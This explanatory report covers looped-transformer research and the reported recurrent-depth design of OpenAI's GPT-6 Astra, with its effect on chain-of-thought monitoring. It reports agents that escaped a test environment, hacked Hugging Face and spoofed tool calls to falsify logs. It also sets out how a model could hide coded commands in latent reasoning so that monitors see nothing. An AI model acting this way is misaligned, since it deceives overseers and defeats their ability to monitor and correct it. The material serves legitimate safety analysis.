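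The researchers had planned on eight loops but reduced the number to four because the training error repeatedly jumped and the weight updates oscillated during the first 3 trillion tokens.

After each loop, a small "exit gate" estimates the probability of stopping there. The model stops when the cumulative probability passes a chosen threshold. If the gate gives 0.2 after the first loop, 0.5 after the second and 0.7 after the third, the cumulative probabilities are 0.2, then 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, then 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.88. With a threshold of 0.8, the model stops after three loops. On MMLU, the smaller model reached about 66% with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with about 67% when it always used four.

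The 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 82.4% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, against 59.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. On MMLU it scored 67.4%, against 73.2% for Qwen3. Its four passes through 1.4 billion parameters take more computation per token than one pass through 4 billion. The result shows that loops save memory for weights, but it is much weaker evidence on whether they save computing power.

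Zhu, Wang and colleagues also tested where the gains came from. They trained small models to memorise invented biographies and found that looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits of information per parameter. But the looped models did much better than ordinary ones of the same size at combining facts and working through nested arithmetic. This supports the pattern in the Google and Geiping results, and here both kinds of model had the same training data.

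ByteDance's researchers then fine-tuned both models to write chains of thought. The table shows how the larger one performed with different numbers of loops, before and after this fine-tuning. The researchers never trained this model with more than four loops.

| Test | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, before fine-tuning | 51.6 | 67.6 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
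| OlympiadBench, after | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 69.2 | 39.3 |
| AIME 2024, after | 3.0 | 52.0 | 70.3 | 64.7 | 56.3 | 39.0 |

Even the model's best results on hard mathematics therefore came from written reasoning with a few loops behind each token.

Attempts to improve the models further with reinforcement learning failed. The standard software for generating text quickly requires every token to take the same path through the network, but the exit gate lets tokens take different paths. Fixing the number of loops at four avoided this problem, but the scores still didn't rise. As with Coconut, the difficulty with reinforcement learning was an obstacle for any company considering the design in late 2025.

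### Why more loops can make a model worse

An operator can't simply run Ouro for more loops to get deeper hidden reasoning, because its accuracy can fall. Yang, Han and colleagues at Nanjing University tested this in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026). The smaller Ouro model's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 20.47% from its peak after eight loops.

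Researchers have treated a recurrent-depth model as a rule that turns one internal state into the next, h → Φ(h). Ideally, the state approaches a fixed point h*, where Φ(h*) = h*, and further loops no longer change the answer. This depends on whether each loop shrinks or enlarges small deviations from h*. A deviation multiplied by 0.9 in each loop shrinks to about 43% of its original size after eight loops, while one multiplied by 1.2 grows more than fourfold.

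Yang and colleagues found that the outcome depends heavily on where the model rescales its vectors. Some common arrangements let information flow freely, but the vectors grow from loop to loop until the answers deteriorate badly. Others keep the vectors within bounds, but the model settles on poor answers. Adding separate opening and closing layers, as Geiping and colleagues did, made little difference to stability. Varying the number of loops during training helped more.

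The researchers' remedy adds a penalty during training when deviations would grow. This reduced the loss on GSM8K after eight loops from 20.47% to 8.26% and raised the peak score by 4.01%. Stability improved but remained imperfect, and hidden depth still depended largely on choices made in training.

### What one loop is worth

Most comparisons between looped and ordinary models favour one side, because they match either the number of parameters or the amount of computation. In April 2026 Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the exchange rate between the two. They trained 116 small models with one, two, four or eight loops. Each had an effective depth of 20 layers, so models of the same width did about the same computation per token. They then fitted a formula for the size of the ordinary model that would predict text equally well after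 the same amount of training data:

N_eff = N_once + r^φ × N_rec

N_once is the number of parameters the model uses once, N_rec is the number in the repeated block, and r is the number of loops. The exponent φ (phi) measures how much repetition helps. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks, and if it were 0, the repeats would add nothing.

Schwethelm and colleagues found φ = 0.46, meaning that a core looped r times is equivalent to r^0.46 times as many ordinary layers. Their four-loop model has two opening layers, a core of four and two closing layers. Since 4^0.46 is about 1.89, the core is equivalent to about 7.6 ordinary layers and the whole model to about 11.6, but it takes as much compute to run as 20. They calculate that a looped model with 410 million parameters performs like an ordinary one with 580 million and takes as much compute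 to train as one with a billion.

The exponent depends on the design. Backpropagating through only some of the loops during training, as Geiping and colleagues did, lowered it to 0.38. "Hyperconnections", which carry two parallel streams of vectors from loop to loop, raised it to 0.65. A company with better methods than the published ones could therefore gain more from each loop without outsiders knowing.

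Applied to a 60-layer model, the exponent of 0.46 gives the following trade between real layers, repeated layers and written tokens.

| Design | Layers stored | Layers run per answer token | Worth in ordinary layers | Hidden depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 layers, run once | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 120 layers, run once | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 60 layers, run twice | 60 | 120 | About 83 | 120 |
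| 60 layers, plus one token of reasoning per answer token | 60 | 120 | No equivalent | 60 |

New layers use computation most effectively but need memory for their weights. Repeating layers saves that memory but gives up part of the benefit. Written tokens need no new weights and add no hidden depth. The fourth column has no equivalent for written tokens because the formula measures how well a model predicts text, not how well it solves a problem over many steps. A model can write 1,000 tokens for a hard problem and none for an easy one, while a simple looped model runs its extra loops on every token.

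The scaling law does not show whether loops help more with reasoning than with predicting text. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models on maths problems or reasoning primitives, probably because their models were too small to show one. Saunshi and colleagues, who used larger models and more training, found an advantage for looped models.

A later paper, *Closing the Loop* (October 2026), compared looped and ordinary models at a more practical size. A looped model with 1.4 billion parameters beat an ordinary one of the same size on all 12 tests, by 14 points on GSM8K, and came close to an ordinary model with 3.9 billion parameters on reasoning and reading comprehension. The looped model took as much computation to run as the larger ordinary model, but 1.4 times as much to train. These results agree with the scaling law on computation, but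 are more favorable to looped models on reasoning.

Loops also use working memory, which some early papers overlooked. As a model generates text, it stores vectors from each layer so that later tokens can attend to them, and in the usual implementation each loop stores its own set. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) lists the extra context needed for repeating layers as "none", which is correct for the length of the text but leaves out these stored vectors. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that both this memory and the waiting time grow with the number of loops, and its subtitle includes the advice to "only loop once". ByteDance found a partial solution for Ouro, which needed a quarter of the memory when it kept only the last loop's vectors while generating text. Its GSM8K score fell only from 78.92% to 78.85%, compared with 18.73% when it kept only the first loop's vectors.

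### Adding loops to a finished model

McLeish and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Geiping's, showed that a developer can convert an existing model into a looped one without a new pretraining run. They worked with three open models of about a billion parameters each. They removed six of TinyLlama's 22 layers, keeping the first four as opening layers and the last twelve as the core and closing layers. They then continued training and gradually raised the average number of loops.

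After the same amount of further training compute, the converted models did better on GSM8K and MATH than the originals. Starting from trained weights was also much more efficient than starting from random ones. After 120 billion tokens, the converted Llama model was still clearly ahead of the model trained from scratch, which McLeish and colleagues estimated would need at least 950 billion tokens to catch up.

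*Encode, Think, Decode*, a paper by Koishekenov, Lipani and Cancedda that appears to have come from Meta, described another conversion method a month earlier. The method kept all the original layers and used a fixed number of loops. McLeish and colleagues note that the paper reported modest gains but not relative to the computation used, so it is hard to tell whether the gains justified the computation. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) later adopted the method's division of a 16-layer model into seven opening, four repeated and five closing layers, and trained versions with an average of up to 32 loops.

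The most direct comparison of loops with written reasoning is Shapiro's *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (August 2026). Shapiro converted a Qwen model with half a billion parameters into a recurrent-depth model. Given a scrambled list of rules such as "Ben passes to Max" and "Max passes to Eve", the model had to work out who would have the object after a certain number of passes. Shapiro trained it to complete one pass per loop, first grading every step and later only the final answer.

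The looped model got 84% of the questions right. A model of the same size that wrote out its steps got 72% and took 7.6 times as long. On problems with more than ten passes, the looped model scored 53% and the other model 2.5%. The loops cover 12 of the model's 24 layers, so running T loops takes as much compute as (1 + T)/2 ordinary passes through the model, or 6.5 passes for 12 loops.

This is a striking result on a very narrow task. The model needed the correct intermediate answers to learn the procedure, and the skill barely transferred to differently worded versions of the task without more training. The model couldn't learn to run the rules backwards without losing the original skill or some of its general ability, and an attempt to let it choose its own number of loops failed. Researchers showed that loops can replace written steps when every step is the same and known in advance,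 which is rarely true of the problems people give to commercial models.

### Nanbeige4.2, a looped model for general use

Boss Zhipin, a Chinese online recruitment company, released Nanbeige4.2-3B in July 2026. Raschka called it the first notable open-weight model he knew of to use a looped transformer. It counts as a deployment because Boss Zhipin offered it for general use, as a compact assistant that can run on a personal computer. Geiping's model and Ouro don't count, because the researchers released those weights to accompany their papers.

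The model has the simplest design in this line of work. It runs all 22 of its layers twice, with no router or exit gate. Its effective depth of 44 layers is less than half that of GPT-3, and it still writes a chain of thought when users want one. The label "looped transformer" would therefore be a misleading sign of neuralese in this model.

According to the technical report *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), the model uses two passes because they clearly increased its capacity while keeping about 75% of an ordinary transformer's token efficiency. More passes added little, slowed training considerably and made it less stable.

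The company trained the model from scratch on 28 trillion tokens after finding that this worked significantly better than converting a finished model. McLeish and colleagues found conversion better in short training runs, but they expected a model trained from scratch to catch up eventually, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict. Conversion may suit a laboratory that wants to add loops cheaply, while a company planning a very long training run has less to gain from it.

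Before further training, the new model scored 92.7% on GSM8K and 63.8% on a harder version of MMLU, compared with 85.9% and 47.6% for an earlier Nanbeige model of the same size. The company had also enlarged and improved the training data, so looping doesn't explain all of the gain. It then applied several rounds of reinforcement learning to the looped model, which ByteDance had tried without benefit. The fixed number of passes probably helped.

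A user soon asked on the model's forum why it was much slower and used much more memory than slightly larger models. Nanbeige's developers replied that the loop and the separate stored vectors for each pass improved quality but slowed the model down. *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (2026) reports that the second pass doubled the peak memory for attention, leaving too little room on a machine with 32 gigabytes for the long written reasoning that agent tasks need. According to Nanbeige's model page, the developers are nevertheless training a successor with a revised loop, Nanbeige4.5, for release later in 2026.

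### What a careful reader could have inferred by mid-2026

The table lists the main papers up to August 2026. The sizes are those of the largest looped model in each.

| Date | Paper | Institutions | Parameters | Does the laboratory's parent company sell frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | Dehghani and colleagues | University of Amsterdam, DeepMind, Google Brain | Under 1B | Google does now |
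| February 2025 | Geiping and colleagues | Tübingen, Maryland, Lawrence Livermore | 3.5B | No |
| 2025 | Saunshi and colleagues | Google Research, Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | Under 1B | Yes, Google |
| July 2025 | Bae and colleagues | KAIST, Mila, three Google divisions | Under 1.7B | Yes, Google |
| October 2025 | *Encode, Think, Decode* | Apparently Meta | About 1B | Yes, if Meta |
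| October 2025 | Zhu, Wang and colleagues | ByteDance and academic partners | 2.6B | Yes, ByteDance |
| November 2025 | McLeish and colleagues | Maryland, New York University, Lawrence Livermore and others | About 1B | No |
| April 2026 | Schwethelm and colleagues | Munich, Imperial College London, Potsdam | About 0.5B | No |
| May 2026 | Yang and colleagues | Nanjing University | 1.4B | No |
| July 2026 | *Nanbeige4.2-3B* | Boss Zhipin | 4B, or 3B without token vectors | No |
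| August 2026 | Shapiro | Single author | 0.5B | No |

By mid-2026, these papers gave good reason to think that recurrent depth was closer to use in products than continuous thoughts were. ByteDance had trained looped models on trillions of tokens, and they performed competitively with larger models on standard tests. Coconut's successors, which use continuous thoughts, were still losing most of their accuracy on long solutions.

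The papers also gave a fair idea of what the first products would look like, and Nanbeige4.2 closely matches it. Small models were the most likely to use loops, because loops reduce the memory needed for weights, which matters most on phones and personal computers. ByteDance had gone from eight loops down to four, and the best results on hard problems still relied on written reasoning.

The case for using loops in a frontier model was weaker, because a company with large data centres can store more weights, and the scaling law implied that new layers would usually be a better use of its computing power. However, loops seemed to help reasoning more than their effect on perplexity suggested, and frontier companies compete on reasoning. Geiping and colleagues also expected looped models to need less communication between chips, a major overhead in large training runs, because each chip does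 more work with the weights it holds. The largest looped model in any of these papers, Nanbeige4.2-3B, had about 4 billion parameters in total, far fewer than a frontier model, and no published experiment showed whether loops or new layers would be better at frontier scale.

The papers were misleading about which company would deploy latent reasoning first. They pointed to Google and ByteDance, and perhaps Meta. None of the papers in the table came from OpenAI.

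## GPT-6 Astra and the reported use of recurrent depth

OpenAI is the first leading laboratory reported to have built recurrent depth into a frontier model. The report came from a leak two days before GPT-6 Astra came out. OpenAI has since given one figure for the depth of Astra's computation, but it has not plainly confirmed or denied that the model loops its layers.

### From the leak to the release

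On a conference call on 1 September 2026, OpenAI officials told reporters that Astra could spot more security flaws than the best model OpenAI then offered, using less computing power, and that it needed extra safeguards before release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. Cybersecurity, the subject of the call, was a sensitive topic for OpenAI because in July its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and the company had paused much of its model development for two weeks. Astra was not involved in the incident.

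The same day, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that had improved Astra's performance but would make it and similar models reveal less of their thinking. An anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development identified the technique as recurrent depth. The reporters also wrote that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible, and that the loss of visibility wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra. Many early reactions missed these qualifications. People inside and outside OpenAI were more worried about what would happen if developers pushed the technique further.

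Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X about four hours later, when it was still 1 September in California, though TNW (2026) dates the reply to 2 September. Pachocki wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He wrote that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's leading model of 2023.

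OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't mention recurrent depth.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

The main claims about Astra rest on very different evidence.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's safety overview and system card |
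| Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth | Pachocki's post |
| Architecture changes did not cause the drop in monitorability | Statements by OpenAI researchers |
| Astra uses recurrent depth | The Information's source; not denied by OpenAI |
| The technique resembles the one that Geiping and colleagues published | The Information's report |

Hashim pointed out that Pachocki's reply didn't deny the use of recurrence. When Hashim's publication, Transformer, asked OpenAI for more detail, the company referred it back to the same post.

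Kahn (2026) went further, reporting in the Fortune article *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited how far it used the looped architecture. That would confirm the architecture's use, but it is Kahn's paraphrase, and the posts quoted in the article are more guarded. Pachocki mentioned "architecture changes" only to say that the decline in monitorability did not depend on them. This suggests that the architecture had changed, but Pachocki didn't say how.

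Some posts by OpenAI staff sound like denials. Tomek Korbak, who was first author on the 2025 joint statement on monitorability and now works on alignment at OpenAI, wrote that the day a frontier laboratory trained a "frontier-scale recurrent" language model would be one of the darkest of the current AI era, and that this day had not come. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, said it was false that the company was using neuralese models.

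Both statements are compatible with looped layers. A looped transformer has to produce a token once its loops are done, whereas older recurrent networks and Coconut pass a hidden state from one position in the text to the next. Korbak and Carroll seem to have been ruling out that kind of carryover. Their colleague Joshua Achiam would neither confirm nor deny any of the reporting.

Astra's use of recurrent depth is therefore reported but not established. The report is probably right, because OpenAI had strong reason to deny it during the uproar over this claim, and its staff rejected the more alarming versions but did not deny the basic one.

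### What "within a factor of two" allows

OpenAI has never published the depth of GPT-4, so Pachocki's ratio doesn't reveal how many layers Astra is equivalent to. As an illustration, Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* supposes that GPT-4 had 120 layers and that Astra has the equivalent of 180. If so, the blog argues, the hidden part of Astra's reasoning is no longer than in an ordinary 180-layer model, which a rival could have released the day before without anyone complaining.

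The ratio limits the hidden serial depth of each token, but we can infer little from it about the number of loops. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, the limit is 240. The table shows how many loops would fit within that limit in some hypothetical designs.

| Layers run once | Layers in the repeated block | Most loops possible | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 2 | 240 |
| 20 | 60 | 3 | 200 |
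| 20 | 40 | 5 | 220 |
| 8 | 20 | 11 | 228 |

These are counts of layers, whereas Pachocki referred to the computation graph, which suggests a count of operations, so the conversion is only approximate.

Pachocki's figure also covers only the models OpenAI had at the time. To deepen an ordinary model, a company has to train a new one, which is slow and expensive. It may be able to deepen a looped model after training by running more loops, though the published research doesn't settle whether this would work. Geiping and colleagues' model ran at twice its average training depth, but ByteDance's Ouro got worse beyond the four loops it had trained on. Whether it would work for Astra depends on how OpenAI trained the model, which the company hasn't described.

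OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to stop at a few loops. Astral Codex Ten points out that each extra loop increases the compute needed for every written token, so the model can write fewer tokens on a fixed compute budget. Past some point, losing that reasoning text reduces quality more than further loops improve it. Boss Zhipin chose two passes for Nanbeige4.2 for similar reasons, without any stated concern for monitoring. A low loop count in Astra is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI held back to protect the chain of thought, though it may have done so. The commercially best number of loops can also change as methods improve.

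Kahn writes that the technique is attractive because it reduces the computing power needed for each prompt. The published experiments show a saving in memory but not in computation per pass. Total computation would fall only if the looped model could be smaller or could solve problems with less written reasoning.

### The link to Geiping and colleagues' paper

The Information compared OpenAI's technique to the recurrent-depth design that Geiping and colleagues published in February 2025. That paper came mainly from university researchers, and OpenAI had no part in it. Kahn reports that OpenAI used loops in only part of the model. This fits the paper's design, which repeats a core between opening and closing layers, better than it fits Nanbeige4.2, which repeats its whole stack. No other public information shows how close the resemblance is.

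A resemblance doesn't show that OpenAI got the idea from the 2025 paper, because the basic technique was much older. Several people made this objection when they saw The Information's story, whose web address calls it a "secret technique", including flyingpenguin in *OpenAI Astra "Secret Technique" Actually a Decade Old*. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, starts the history with the Universal Transformer of 2018. OpenAI could have begun from that work, from the 2025 paper or from its own experiments.

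The paper came out about 19 months before the product, so the public had known of the modern design for that long. This interval may have little to do with how long OpenAI took to adopt the design. For forecasting, the length of the interval matters less than the order in which outsiders learned the facts.

| Date | What became public | What an outsider could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | The Universal Transformer | A transformer can usefully repeat its layers |
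| February 2025 | Geiping and colleagues' paper | The idea works in a language model of 3.5 billion parameters |
| July 2025 | The joint statement on monitorability | Researchers at several laboratories, including OpenAI, see such designs as a risk |
| 1 September 2026 | The Information's report | OpenAI reportedly uses recurrent depth in Astra |
| Later that day | Pachocki's reply | Astra's depth is at most about twice GPT-4's |
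| 3 September 2026 | Astra and its system card | The model is on sale and is harder to monitor |

Outsiders thus had 19 months' notice that the technique existed, but two days' notice that OpenAI was reported to be using it. No laboratory announced this use in a paper. Without the leak, a forecaster looking at frontier models in September 2026 would have recorded recurrent depth as a censored case, with no first use yet observed. The system card would have shown a drop in monitorability, but that could have had many causes.

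The paper did serve as a general warning. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues cited its design as one that might end chain-of-thought monitoring. Pachocki co-wrote that statement, as did Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and Daniel Kokotajlo, three of the people most alarmed by the news about Astra. TNW observed that both sides of the dispute had written about the problem together fourteen months earlier and agreed on what should happen next.

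They recommended that a developer deploying such an architecture explain the decision in the system card. A reader might expect to find this explanation in the "Model Data and Training" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). That section covers data filtering and the reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason, but not the architecture. The statement didn't bind OpenAI, but the company's chief scientist had put his name to it.

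### Why safety researchers were alarmed

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, wrote that if the report was true it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". But he inferred from the article that OpenAI had limited the recurrence and that Astra still depended on written reasoning. He mainly feared that developers would take the natural next step and add loops until a model did nearly all its reasoning in vectors.

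Greenblatt had taken part in an outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which the investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. Those agents had also spoofed tool calls, falsifying the record of what they asked other programs to do. Greenblatt described how a model with extensive latent reasoning could go further. It could work out a code in its vectors, hide a real command inside a harmless-looking one, have its own software carry out the hidden command, and receive the result in the same code. An investigator would then find nothing suspicious in the chain of thought or the log. Current models would probably leave traces in their text if they planned something this elaborate.

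Shlegeris, also of Redwood, worried that OpenAI could now develop the technique further, increase the recurrence enormously and destroy chain-of-thought monitoring. Alex Mallen, another safety researcher, added that outsiders would now find it harder to tell whether OpenAI was being safe. Mallen also expected models that reason privately for long periods to develop concepts people don't have. By then a company might find it very difficult to return to models that think in ordinary language.

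Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, worried that even if OpenAI went no further, other companies might. Kahn reports that several experts also feared that OpenAI's move would make the technique normal and that rivals would extend it until models' reasoning was completely opaque. Some people in the field therefore objected to any step that weakens monitoring, however small, and Hashim reports that they saw it as crossing the Rubicon. Their position is also practical, because companies can easily understand a norm against all such designs, while a limit on depth requires them to agree on a number and a way to measure it.

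Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote before Pachocki's reply that OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that the move was "potentially reckless". He noted that OpenAI had promised to invest heavily in real-time monitoring of chains of thought after the Hugging Face incident, so a shift away from readable reasoning would undercut its safety plan.

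### How opinions changed after Pachocki's reply

The clearest reversal came from Thomas Larsen, a colleague of Kokotajlo's. He had first called the report "very bad if true" and pointed out that neuralese didn't appear in the scenario *AI 2027* until March 2027. After Pachocki gave the depth figure, Larsen called it great news that the change seemed to be only a minor increase in hidden serial depth. He still thought it very important that companies go no further until they had much better alignment and interpretability tools.

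Kokotajlo changed his view less. He thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low but said the direction was still worrying. He urged Pachocki to help set up an industry-wide standard for monitorability, with proper technical specifications. Greenblatt was still concerned that OpenAI might have trained Astra to use many more loops than it was running, which would let the company easily raise the number under competitive pressure. He was also concerned that other companies might build deeper looped models even if OpenAI didn't.

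A researcher who posts as xuan had not been very alarmed to begin with. Xuan argued that looped transformers had been public for years, that a few loops are much like a few more layers, and that training difficulties made very deep recurrence unlikely. Xuan said that around 100 forward passes' worth of computation before each token would prove this view wrong, and Pachocki's figure ruled that out. The forecast was good, and it rested on published research showing that training became unstable as loops were added.

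OpenAI's researchers also claimed that recurrent depth wasn't the reason Astra was harder to monitor. Korbak attributed the difficulty to a jump in intelligence rather than to architecture changes. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* calls the mention of architecture changes "almost certainly a reference to recurrent depth".

Raschka independently argues for part of this claim. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write out less reasoning. In the previous generation, GPT-5.6 Luna used 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concluded that Sol was hiding its reasoning. This plausibly explains the shorter chains of thought, but not why Astra also became better at controlling what it writes in them.

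In *An Alien Mind*, his essay of 6 September, Pachocki gave three reasons for the decline. Models now mix their reasoning with communication and tool use, some of which OpenAI has to supervise during training. They are getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning. And better pretraining makes them much smarter even when they don't reason in words.

The third reason doesn't rule out the architecture as a cause. A company normally decides to loop layers before pretraining begins, so that the model can do more computation before it writes each token. If loops helped Astra, the benefit would appear as better pretraining performance and stronger reasoning without words. OpenAI could isolate the effect of the loops by training otherwise identical models with and without them, but outsiders can't isolate it from Pachocki's list.

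OpenAI's staff also disagreed in public about how important it is to keep models' reasoning readable. Achiam argued that readable reasoning was always too fragile to be a long-term safety measure, and that coordinating everyone around it was a mistake. Yo Shavit, of the OpenAI Foundation, answered that expecting a useful tool to break eventually is no reason to break it early, especially without a replacement. The disagreement matters for predicting OpenAI's next models because Pachocki's assurances depend on the company continuing to value the chain of thought.

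### A dispute without audited facts

Almost none of the people arguing on either side had seen the design. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had by then joined OpenAI, called the claim that OpenAI was "doing neuralese" false and said the panic showed the need for regulation. He compared the dispute to judging public companies' finances by arguments on social media instead of audited accounts. He wanted independent, safety-minded experts to examine laboratories' architectural decisions and tell the government and the public what they thought.

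Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, agreed, but added that until such a system exists, the world will be left with shouting on social media. In this case, the shouting prompted Pachocki to give the depth figure within hours of the first complaints. The safety documents of 3 September show no sign that OpenAI had planned to publish it.

Achiam objected to learning about Astra through the press for a different reason. He argued that revealing how a company trains or runs a frontier model helps its competitors catch up, so disclosing such methods should require an extraordinary public interest. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, thought that other companies would probably find the technique soon anyway, and might care less about monitoring. Achiam's argument still has some force, because although the Geiping paper had publicly explained how to build a looped model, the leak suggested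 that the design was worth using at the frontier, which no published experiment had shown. An audit of the kind Ball proposed could check a company's claims about depth without revealing to its rivals which methods work.

### What OpenAI has published since

Kahn reported that Pachocki promised to share more details of Astra's architecture. In the passages of the post quoted by the press, however, he promised only to explain why monitorability was declining for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. *An Alien Mind*, published five days later, gives that explanation but doesn't mention recurrent depth or give a number of loops. The closest it comes is a hope of better understanding how training objectives interact with the "forms of test-time compute the model uses", a phrase that could cover loops as well as written reasoning.

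Pachocki also made a broader commitment at Astra's launch event. According to TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra*, he said that OpenAI would not accept a loss of monitoring ability beyond a certain level, and would withhold scaling until it regained enough confidence. OpenAI made a similar pledge in the system card, and neither pledge sets a maximum depth. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI didn't elaborate in the card on how it might define the acceptable loss of monitoring ability.

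OpenAI revised the card several times in September. The company lists changes to the alignment section, corrected scores on a health test, and appendices on two smaller GPT-6 models and on its "dots" agents, but no additions about architecture.

The company's November research on what affects monitorability was more directly relevant. It found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. This doesn't contradict Korbak, since an effect can be real in general but small in Astra. But it does make it reasonable to ask OpenAI how large the effect is in Astra.

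OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, which covers the next versions of Astra and Sol, on 17 November 2026. It again has a section on model data and training, followed by long sections on biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement risks. None of the headings from the safety overview to the threat modelling mentions recurrent depth or architecture. This is weak evidence about the models, because the first Astra card had no such heading either.

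## How much Astra reasons without writing

Whether the papers gave a true warning depends on whether GPT-6 Astra counts as a latent-reasoning model. The basic definition, multi-step computation in a model's vectors, can't settle this, because every large language model does some. A stricter standard could use any of three tests:

- **Recurrence.** The model runs some of its layers more than once for each token, or feeds its own vectors back as input.
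- **Depth.** Its hidden serial depth is well above that of ordinary models.
- **Ability.** It solves hard tasks without writing any reasoning.

A model can pass one test and fail the others. Nanbeige4.2-3B repeats its layers but is shallower than GPT-3. An ordinary model with 1,000 layers would be very deep without repeating any of them, and a well-trained ordinary model might solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning.

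| Test | Nanbeige4.2-3B | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | Yes | None reported | Reported, not established |
| Depth | No, 44 layers | No, by OpenAI's figure | No, by OpenAI's figure |
| Ability (no-CoT horizon in maths) | Unknown | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The published papers are mostly about recurrence. Overseers care more about how much a model can reason without writing, because that reasoning leaves a monitor less to read.

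### What OpenAI's depth figure allows

The main evidence on depth is Pachocki's statement that the computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Astral Codex Ten points out that GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96, so OpenAI had doubled its models' depth before without causing alarm.

Suppose again that GPT-4 had 120 layers, and that working out a harmful plan takes 1,000 successive layers of computation. The table shows how often the model would have to write something down while working out the plan.

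| Model | Layers per token | Forward passes needed | Tokens written before the last pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, as assumed | 120 | 9 | 8 |
| Astra, at OpenAI's limit | 240 | 5 | 4 |
| 120 layers, run ten times | 1,200 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, and a real plan would need far more tokens because each one carries so little information. But they illustrate how a modest increase in depth roughly halves the number of points where the reasoning has to pass through text, while a large increase removes them. If Pachocki's figure means what it appears to mean, Astra fails the depth test.

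### Whether depth can build up across tokens

One objection is that a limit on each token's depth may not limit the depth of a whole response. Korbak and colleagues' argument for monitoring depends on information never moving down to an earlier layer. In an ordinary transformer it can't, because layer 10, for example, reads only the vectors that layer 10 stored for earlier tokens.

A looped model keeps this property if each loop has its own store. Separate stores take a lot of memory, and Geiping and colleagues described a way to save some of it by having loops share stores. For example, a model that runs ten loops might have only five stores. Loop 6 then overwrites what loop 1 stored, loop 7 overwrites what loop 2 stored, and so on. When the model starts on the next token, loop 1 reads what loop 6 stored, so a result from late in one token's computation reaches the start of the next without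 becoming a word.

Each new token can therefore add five loops to the longest hidden path. Over n tokens, the path has

10 + 5 × (n − 1) loops.

That is 10 for one token and 5,005 for 1,000 tokens. The model would still write a token at each step, but the text could be harmless filler while the reasoning continued in the stored vectors.

Sharing of this kind is a realistic engineering choice. ByteDance's Ouro lost almost no accuracy on GSM8K when it kept only the last loop's vectors, which also lets late results reach the early loops of the next token. But a model can have this path without using it, and Ouro's score didn't improve, so there is no sign that the path helped it reason. Ordinary pretraining wouldn't teach a model to use the path, because it processes all the positions in a text together, one loop at a time. Loop 1 of each token therefore runs before loop 6 of the previous token.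 A model would have to learn to use the path from text it generated one token at a time.

OpenAI hasn't said how Astra stores its vectors, or whether Pachocki's figure applies to one token or a whole response. If late loops feed the early loops of later tokens, Astra would be recurrent in much the sense that Korbak and Carroll seemed to rule out. Their statements make heavy sharing of this kind unlikely, but a description of the design would be stronger evidence.

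### How researchers measure reasoning without text

The ability test can be run without knowing the model's architecture. It usually measures the no-CoT time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes at a set success rate without writing any reasoning.

Ward, Gould and Woodruff describe the trend before Astra in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a joint paper from Redwood Research and other safety groups. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks covering maths, coding, knowledge, tool use and safety-related questions. They used prompts and output format restrictions to stop each model from reasoning in text before answering.

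To judge how hard a question was, they estimated how long a person would need with pencil, paper and a calculator. Some of these times came from existing data or small trials with people, and the rest were estimates by Claude Opus 4.7. They then fitted a curve, which can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where P(t) is the chance that the model solves a task that takes a person time t, and k measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, so h is the horizon.

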